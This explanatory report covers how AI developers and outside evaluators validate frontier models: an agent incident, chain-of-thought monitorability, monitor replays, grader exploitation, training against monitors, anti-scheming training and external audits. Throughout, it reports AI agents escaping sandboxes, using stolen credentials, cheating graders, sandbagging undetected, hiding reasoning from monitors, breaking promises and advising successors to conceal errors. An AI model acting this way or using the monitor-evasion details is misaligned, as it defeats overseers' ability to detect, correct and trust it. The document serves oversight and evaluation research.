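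The researchers delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. These analysts made mistakes that people did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that an analyst had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed.

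It also considered the investigation completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The broad findings are probably sound, because they rest on hundreds of transcripts and a second source. Individual anecdotes are less reliable, because in some cases no person read enough of the transcript to confirm them.

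The researchers also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from rerunning the model under changed conditions to see, for instance, whether it would have done something worse. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace misconduct to particular training runs, and that this could take weeks or months.

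### Chain-of-thought monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

The Hugging Face investigation relied heavily on agents writing down what they were doing, which future agents may not do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes out its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

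One way to measure this is to change something that ought to affect the model and see whether a monitor can tell. OpenAI runs the same problem several times with the change and several times without it. If p₁ is the share of runs with some outcome after the change and p₀ the share without it, the effect is

TE = p₁ − p₀.

Suppose the change is a forbidden hint, and the model gives the hinted answer in 70 percent of runs with the hint and 30 percent without. The effect is 0.4, so the hint clearly influenced many answers, and there is an influence for a monitor that reads the reasoning to detect. If the effect is zero or negative, the measure is undefined or uninformative, because the change did not produce the behaviour the monitor should detect. With only a few runs per problem, an effect can also appear by chance.

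By OpenAI's measures, GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. Its system card reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed.

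Those adversarial results show what Astra can do when told to, but in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than Sol to break security rules. OpenAI also found no evidence of steganography, in which a model hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI infers that the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model that must work through a long problem in writing leaves more for a monitor to read.

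But lower monitorability also weakens some of the evidence that Astra behaves well. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Suppose each model had misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor had caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's. Astra would have had half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI's other results make this extreme case unlikely, but the full drop in flags can't be counted as better behavior until someone measures how much of Astra's misconduct the monitor misses. Tests that score the model's actions without reading its reasoning are better evidence of how it behaves.

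Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same parts of the network several times and so allows more computation before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying this design and taking it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. They did not necessarily blame the design for making Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. If models' reasoning keeps getting harder to read, developers will have to rely more on records of what the model did and on activations, where probes are still unproven against new kinds of misconduct.

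### Testing the monitors

A developer needs to know how often its monitors miss something, which it can't learn from the alarms alone. One way to find out is to replay an incident it already understands. In October 2026, OpenAI ran the recorded activity from July through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

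The result is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this very incident, so the replay is a weaker test than a new incident would be. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and nobody outside the company had published a check of it when the results came out. Even when a monitor raises an alert, someone has to act on it, and the alarm in June was ignored. In an earlier replay of a small set of cases from internal use, the monitor caught considerably more than the previous safeguards, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor, but the company already knew about those cases too.

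A live case from September is better evidence, because nobody had written it into a test beforehand. During a training run, a model reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, the system that looks up web addresses. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. This is still only one success, and a list of caught incidents leaves out any that the monitors missed.

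In July, OpenAI's misconduct monitors were not running on the cyber tests where the attack began, so their accuracy made no difference. If a monitor catches 90 percent of the serious cases in the activity it covers, but covers only half of all activity, it catches 45 percent overall if the cases are evenly spread. They probably aren't, because tests that switch off a model's safeguards are among the most likely places for trouble. OpenAI now monitors every training run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra.

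Outsiders can look for gaps that the developer has not thought of. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. It recommends that outside reviewers check whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff review and escalate the flags properly. A replay mainly tests how reliably monitors flag harmful behaviour. In OpenAI's summer incidents, monitoring coverage and staff handling of flags also failed, and a reviewer who saw only the monitor's scores would have missed both failures.

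## Changing the model in response to its test results

A monitor can only find faults, so the developer has to change the model to fix them. The fourth assumption is that this change removes the fault and not just its visible sign. The coding agent's clean fifth round is reassuring only if this assumption holds.

### One round of the loop

Each round of refinement has four steps: run, score, update and retest. An outsider can contribute at every one of them.

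The developer first runs the current checkpoint on a batch of tasks, usually with several attempts at each. Apollo Research says outsiders can take part by sending the developer a fixed set of tests to run or by querying the checkpoints directly. Querying directly is more useful because the evaluator can follow up on anything odd.

A grader then scores each attempt. An outsider can look for loopholes in the grader and read the scored attempts to find out whether training rewarded the model for misconduct, which no test of a checkpoint can show. A model that was rewarded for cheating throughout its training is a greater concern than one that cheats on an outsider's test.

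Suppose the coding agent attempts the same bug eight times. Two attempts pass honestly, one passes because the agent edited the test, and five fail. A common method credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average, which here is 3/8, or 0.375. Each passing attempt gets +0.625 and each failing one gets −0.375, so training reinforces the cheat as strongly as either honest repair. If the bug is so difficult that only the cheat passes, the average drops to 0.125, the cheat gets +0.875, and training reinforces no other behaviour in the group. Training a model on tasks it can't solve honestly is therefore a very effective way to teach it to cheat. One such task was the spreadsheet task of 8 May, whose documents OpenAI's agent could not open.

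The developer also intervenes by hand, for example by repairing a grader or adding examples of good conduct. Apollo Research wants developers to log each intervention with the observation that prompted it, and to share the log with outside reviewers. Apollo's pilot assessment at OpenAI includes access to such records, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

In the last step, the developer tests the changed model. METR (2024) recommended using two sets of tasks. The developer works on failures in the first set until it has dealt with the main causes, and only then runs the second. Some failures are spurious, caused by something like a broken tool, and the developer may fix these or count the run as a success. Because this gives the developer a lot of discretion, METR suggested that a third party review how it handled each failure.

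Outsiders don't always get to take part in the retest. During a pilot review in summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

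If an outside evaluator reports a failure and the developer trains the model on it, passing the same test again shows little about similar failures elsewhere. The evaluator therefore needs some tests whose results it shares in detail and others that it keeps to itself.

### Exploiting the grader

Graders can be easy to fool. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents exploited every task in some well-known benchmarks, for example by putting code that rewrote the test results into configuration files. The auditors had encouraged the agents to cheat, so the audit shows that the loopholes exist but is weak evidence of how often a model would use them unprompted.

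In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model tries to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. Running on METR's standard agent software, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

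The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it did not show. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

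This is a serious problem for a refinement loop, because a developer compares each version with the last. A new version of the coding agent may score lower because it cheats less, even if it is just as skilled as before. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of a task can influence how much a model cheats, so developers also need to use identical instructions when they compare cheating rates.

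Cheating of this kind is also different from scheming, because a model can cheat often and fairly openly without any long-term plan to deceive its developer. In tests that included pre-release checkpoints, Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol carried a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, according to its *Scheming research* page.

### Models that follow the grader

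A model that cheats on tests might have learned a general strategy, such as "find out what the grader rewards and do that". Closing one loophole would then change what the model does without changing what it aims for. Closing loopholes one at a time would work well if each cheat were instead a separate bad habit.

A model that aims to please the grader is hard to detect, because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell the two kinds of model apart by changing what models believe about their graders. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards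 finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership insists on finishing the task at any cost. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and measured the difference in their behaviour.

A model that reads about the grader's preferences in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour, as some models did. Changing only the model's belief about the grader isn't enough either, because a helpful model may infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences rules out that explanation for why a model does what the grader rewards.

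The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from the o3 training run in which metagaming had grown, again before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the effect of the belief had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, about falsifying logs, showed the same pattern.

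Most of the experiments used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests and four checkpoints, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and even fictional EU laws. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents. Schoen reports a similar drift in a toy environment, where the model followed hints about reward more and direct instructions less as training continued.

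The method also gave sensible results where the researchers knew what to expect. They trained three models, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership, and could mostly tell them apart using the method, though the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader in three of the four tests. They then tried the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In a test of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so training on particular cheats seems to have taught at least the first model a broader tendency to follow the grader.

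The o3 results come from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and customers never used these checkpoints. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. Still, these results are the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can shift a model from pursuing the intended goal to pursuing the score. The coding agent's developer should take them seriously, because each of the five rounds of repairs to the grader also taught the agent what the grader rewards.

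### Training against a monitor

A developer can also use the monitor as a grader and penalise every run that it flags, to try to get rid of cheating. However, this can reward the model for cheating in ways that the monitor doesn't detect.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard bug passes 30 percent of the time and a cheat always passes. The monitor catches 90 percent of cheats that the agent writes about in its chain of thought, and 10 percent of those it doesn't mention. A pass earns one point, and a flagged run earns nothing. The average rewards are then

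- honest attempt: 0.3
- cheat that the agent writes about: 0.1
- cheat that it doesn't mention: 0.9

Without the monitor, both kinds of cheating would earn one point. With it, open cheating earns less than honest work, as the developer wanted. But silent cheating still earns three times as much as honest work, so training will reinforce it if the model happens upon it. The developer could subtract points for flagged runs, but the penalty would have to be more than six points for honest work to earn more than silent cheating (0.9 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3). With a penalty that large, even a small rate of false alarms would heavily punish honest runs.

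*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports an early OpenAI experiment that showed this effect. The researchers penalised a model for thoughts that revealed an intention to cheat. After heavy training of this kind, the model still cheated but no longer wrote its intention down. UK AISI cites this work in a list of research problems on the side effects of training. OpenAI now keeps the chain of thought away from its graders.

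Staff can put pressure on a model's chain of thought even when no grader scores it. If they read an alarming passage in the model's reasoning, they may respond by training it on examples with nicer reasoning. They are then selecting the reasoning, as a grader would. Apollo Research points out that after enough repetitions, the result becomes hard to distinguish from direct training against the chain of thought. Each response can be reasonable on its own, and the pressure becomes visible only to someone who reads the whole log of interventions. Nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is safe.

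Newer results suggest that models may conceal things even when no one trains against their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite several examples from Anthropic's 2026 system cards. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's activations found signs that it was aware of a grader in around 5 percent of sampled training runs, including some where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

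During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to OpenAI findings described in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026). METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such conduct, and partly credited OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect this conduct, it would probably also detect worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misconduct, since repeated training might have taught it to evade the monitors.

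The coding agent's fifth round, with no flags, fits that description. The developer needs a measure of cheating that never affected the agent's training. For example, it could rerun the finished repairs against a second set of tests that the agent could not see or edit. If the repairs pass these tests as often as the visible ones, the agent has probably stopped faking them. If many repairs fail, the agent has probably become better at hiding its cheating.

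### How a held-out test wears out

Even a good held-out test becomes less informative each time the developer changes the model in response to the test result. Simple mathematics shows how fast this happens.

Suppose the test has n cases, drawn at random from the tasks that customers will bring. A version of the agent has a true failure rate p on such tasks and a measured rate p̂ on the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the two differ by more than some margin ε:

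Pr(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

If the developer tests k versions, the chance that at least one measurement is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Let δ be the risk of error that the developer will accept. Setting 2ke^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 cases and a 5 percent risk, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one version and 6.4 for a hundred. Testing a hundred versions widens the margin by only about two points because it depends on the logarithm of k, the number of versions.

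But this guarantee requires the developer to choose all hundred versions before seeing any results. In a refinement loop, each version depends on the scores of earlier ones, which in turn depend on the particular cases in the test, so the guarantee no longer applies. In an extreme example, someone who knows none of the answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions submits 100 sheets of random answers and learns each sheet's exact score. By luck, a typical sheet scores a little more than one percentage point above or below 50 percent. They keep the sheets that scored above half, reverse every answer on the others, and let the 100 sheets vote on each question. The combined sheet will score about 60 percent on this test, because each score reveals a little about the correct answers, but it would still get only 50 percent on new questions. With 1,000 sheets, the score on the original test rises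 to about 79 percent.

The error in this example grows in proportion to √(k/n). Dwork and colleagues (2015) showed that adding random noise to the reported scores slows this growth. If the noise is large enough to hide the effect of any single case, the developer can't fit the model closely to individual cases. Under later refinements of their analysis, the error with noise added grows roughly in proportion to k^(1/4)/√n.

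| How the versions came about | Error | Value for n = 1,000 and k = 100 | What the value leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed before testing | √(ln(2k/δ)/2n) | 6.4 points, for δ = 0.05 | Nothing (this is the full bound) |
| Each chosen using exact earlier scores | can grow like √(k/n) | 32 points | A constant factor, about one third in the voting example |
| Each chosen using noisy earlier scores | roughly k^(1/4)/√n | 10 points | Constant and logarithmic factors |

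Only the first value is a guarantee. The other two show how the error grows. If the developer tests four times as many versions, the second value doubles and the third rises by about 40 percent. Restoring the missing factors may make the guarantee for noisy scores too weak to be useful on a test this small.

All three rows also assume that the cases are independent and resemble real work, the grader is right, and the model doesn't recognise the test. A thousand tasks from 20 repositories contain much less information than a thousand tasks each from a different repository.

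A margin of 6.4 points is also too wide to be useful for rare faults. If one version shows no misconduct in 1,000 held-out runs, its true rate of misconduct is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the developer picked that version from a hundred that were fixed in advance, the limit rises to about 0.8 percent, because 100 × e^(−1,000p), where p is the true rate, falls to 0.05 at p = 0.0076. At that limit, an agent that handles a million tasks could still misbehave in about 7,600 of them.

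A less demanding protection than noise is to have an outsider hold the test and answer only "pass" or "fail", with the developer stopping at the first pass. Until then the developer has heard only "fail", so the test's contents have not influenced how it built any version. The versions therefore count as fixed in advance, and the margin for a hundred of them is again 6.4 points. This protection no longer holds once the outsider explains a failure.

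### Why public tests lasted longer than expected

In practice, heavily used tests have often remained much more reliable than the worst case suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two image recognition tests that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet, and Recht and colleagues thought these images were probably a little harder. But the models that did best on the old test generally did best on the new one too, which one would not expect if researchers had been fitting their models to the old images. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined over a hundred machine learning competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

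This is reassuring for a developer who has a large test and wants to know which of two versions fixes more bugs. It is less reassuring for one who needs the actual failure rate, since the scores on ImageNet did not hold up even though the ranking did. It doesn't cover rare misconduct, where a few cases decide the result.

Unlike the image classifiers, an agent may be able to look for the answers. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that some agents taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, realised after about 30 million tokens of work that they were in a test and searched the web for its specification. They also warn about developers tuning models to a benchmark's format, which they suspect could raise scores even if the model has never seen a test case. If so, a secret test in a familiar format would still overstate a model's ability.

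### Anti-scheming training

Refinement may still work despite these problems. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately doing badly in a test. They first trained the models on examples of reasoning about written rules that included a ban on covert actions. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only what the models did. In a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo Research explained that the researchers wanted to put as little pressure as possible on the chain of thought, though the first stage inevitably put some pressure on it.

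The researchers tested the models in 26 held-out set-ups with more than 180 environments, well beyond those used in training. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

New environments do not help if the model can still tell that they are tests. The training made the models write more explicitly about being tested, and this awareness reduced covert actions. If the trained o3 behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test and otherwise exactly as before, it would have had to recognise at least 97 percent of the tests to explain the whole drop in covert actions. That seems high, so the training probably also changed how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test. But no one can measure recognition well enough to say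 how much of the drop comes from each cause. Højmark and colleagues add that this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the models had been more aware of their graders during training.

The study also tested whether the improvement lasts. The researchers gave one model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor, then applied the alignment training. The training suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back. In another experiment, they trained a model first for safety and then only for performance, and its deceptive actions increased again. Developers should repeat their safety tests after any later training, even if it is unrelated to safety.

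The study didn't show that the training had taught OpenAI's models to deceive people more effectively, though it could not rule this out. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users*, wrote that OpenAI had unintentionally done so. But the OpenAI sentence he quotes describes a risk, that such training might end up "simply teaching the model to scheme more carefully and covertly".

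### Automated researchers

An AI system can also run the whole loop and try far more corrections than people could. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic with agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the scores and tried again.

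The study is a good example of how to hold tests back. It used three levels.

1. The agents optimised their scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault. They learned the scores but never saw the test cases.
2. A further benchmark stayed hidden from them, and the researchers used it to choose which of the leading methods to examine further.
3. Petri, the automated auditing software, then tested the chosen method in open-ended conversations, and nobody selected anything on the basis of its results.

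The score on the first level was hard to raise by fixing only what one benchmark measured. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes the root. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, and a single share of zero makes the combined score zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly damaged general abilities.

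The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The chosen methods also did better in almost all the Petri audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark. The results support the fourth assumption, with the qualification that a correction is more likely to be real if the model had to do well on several different measures of the same fault.

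The best methods also outscored the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and each winning method was the best of roughly 150. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of about two points, the winner's score would still be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

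Some agents discovered this weakness themselves. Monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model. The researchers excluded all the flagged attempts, only one of which, a lucky resubmission, had reached the top three for its fault. They note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate doesn't mean the monitors would catch one that was trying hard.

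Each agent also had to write up its method before seeing any result, and a second monitor compared the write-up with the code. This produces the kind of log that Apollo Research wants from human developers, and it takes much less staff time.

Chen and colleagues then tried the approach on a far stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

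That is impressive for so little data, but the score came from Petri. Nobody optimised for Petri in the main experiments, whereas here Sonnet 5 was optimising for it directly, so the 65 percent is weaker evidence of general improvement. The researchers did reject data that made the model more aware of being tested, which removes one way of getting a good score for the wrong reason. They did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the earlier anti-scheming results suggest they might not.

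The approach also depends on already knowing what to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated researchers could make systematic errors in these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and confine their claims to faults that existing tests can measure. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, an outsider could have provided some of the missing evidence by holding back one more fault, or a different auditing tool, that Sonnet 5 had never optimised for.

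## What makes validation external

Withholding a test from the developer only works if the developer can't insist on seeing it. The fifth assumption is that people outside the company can check the other four without depending on the developer. Some dependence is unavoidable, because nobody can examine an unreleased model without its owner's cooperation. That dependence matters when it could change what an evaluator concludes or what the public learns of those conclusions.

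External validation differs from three more common kinds of check. In an internal review, the reviewers work for the developer, and the managers who want to release the coding agent may be able to overrule them. In paid red-teaming, a developer hires outsiders to make a model misbehave. They may find more flaws than a formal evaluation would, but they normally report to their client, so the public may never learn what they found. In certification, an outsider compares a product or a company with a fixed standard. The certifier can be fully independent, but the certificate covers only what the standard's writers thought of. If the standard required a monitor on every training run, the coding agent's developer would pass even if its monitor missed every cheat that the agent didn't write about.

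*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It also calls for auditors to set their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company picked. OpenAI similarly describes independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular ability.

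### Five ways to depend on a developer

An evaluator may need the developer's money, its agreement on what to study, its data, its machines or its permission to publish. The developer can stop an unwelcome finding by withholding any one of these.

Money is the most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, whereas Anthropic directly funds the evaluators it gets from Accenture, a consulting company. But an unpaid evaluator may also want to please the developer, because the developer decides whether there will be another assessment and members of the team may hope to work there one day. The Straits Times also reports that some critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because it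 has ties to people who work for Anthropic or invest in it. A fixed fee from a fund that many companies pay into might leave an evaluator freer than unpaid work that a single company can end. Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Brundage and colleagues would also require evaluators to disclose financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from the industry.

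The choice of questions can matter more than the fee. Suppose the coding agent has one serious fault, which could be in any of ten areas, and the developer opens five of them to an outsider. The outsider has an even chance of looking in the right area if the developer picks the five at random, but a developer that knows where the fault is can reduce that chance to zero without lying. Freedom to choose methods doesn't help if the outsider can't apply them to the area with the fault. Some limit on scope is unavoidable in a short assessment, so evaluators should at least publish the questions they asked to study but could not.

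An evaluator may have the right question but lack the data to answer it. The problem is harder when the developer draws up the list of documents to share, because an evaluator who receives every document on the list still has no way of knowing what is missing from it.

If outsiders run their tests on the developer's machines, the developer controls which checkpoint they test and what is logged. An outside environment avoids this but can have its own faults, such as Irregular's open internet connection at three developers. Once the model is public, an evaluator could repeat some of the tests on its own machines and see whether the results agree.

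Company control over publication is the least obvious threat to an evaluator's independence, and it can undo independence in everything else. Suppose evaluators accept no money, choose their own questions and have full access, but need the company's approval to publish. They carry out 100 assessments and find a serious fault in 20. If they could publish freely, readers would see all 100 reports. If the company blocks every unfavourable report, readers see only the 80 favourable ones, each of them still accurate. Readers are misled only if they don't know that the other 20 assessments took place.

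Now suppose that the company can't block a report but can delete passages, and that the evaluator may not mention the deletions. Readers then see 100 favourable reports, one in five of which omits a fault. Quiet editing can therefore do more harm than an open veto. Announcing every assessment before it starts is the remedy for a veto, but for quiet editing evaluators need the right to say publicly that a deletion affected the conclusions. Neither measure helps if evaluators soften the draft beforehand because they expect trouble.

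### What each level of access can establish

An evaluator with more access can check more kinds of claims. For the coding agent, four levels of access would allow roughly the following checks.

| Access | What an evaluator could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That the agent cheats on some task, and how often it cheats on the evaluator's own tasks | Why it cheated, and whether it recognised the test |
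| Visible reasoning | Whether the agent wrote about graders or planned to cheat | What it left unwritten, and whether training taught it to |
| Weights, checkpoints and training data | Whether training rewarded cheating, and in which round the habit appeared | Whether the records are complete, and how the company responds to warnings |
| Employee-like access | Whether the monitors were running, and whether staff acted on alarms | What the company deliberately conceals |

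Querying an agent can prove that it has a fault, but failing to find one this way is weak evidence that none exists. Someone with the training records could discover that round two rewarded the agent for recognising test inputs, and would then know what to look for. Someone working on site might hear that the monitor was down for half of round five, which would explain the absence of flags better than any property of the agent.

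Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluations have stayed at the first level, even when the developer supplied a version of the model without its safeguards.

In practice the levels overlap. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can examine training data and rewards and query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News, but it can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised. METR's team at Anthropic works among the staff but doesn't normally see the models' architecture. An evaluator with deep technical access may therefore know less about how a company makes decisions than one who works in its offices and can contact its staff.

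Data can't easily replace conversations with employees, because an engineer can volunteer something an evaluator wouldn't have known to search for in a database. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

### How much a reviewer has to take on trust

Two reviews can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation.

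AAL-1 matches the best practice of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, so a developer that set out to deceive its auditors might still succeed under the best arrangement available.

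METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outsider can do with limited access. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 and asked METR to review it. METR (2025) found the evidence reasonably complete and considered the redactions in the public version justified on balance and accurately marked. But it objected to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR found the claim imprecise about which tasks it covered, and did not think it applied to simple reasoning about misaligned goals.

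METR's review was useful, and METR published its disagreement. But for many claims it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it thought the process would not work if a developer tried to game it. A reviewer in this position can find a flaw in an argument much more easily than a false statement in the evidence.

METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February 2026 report, drew more deeply on the company's records. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The section under review relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its work. METR tried to mark each place where such evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers can tell which conclusions depend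 on METR's judgement of non-public material, though they still can't check them.

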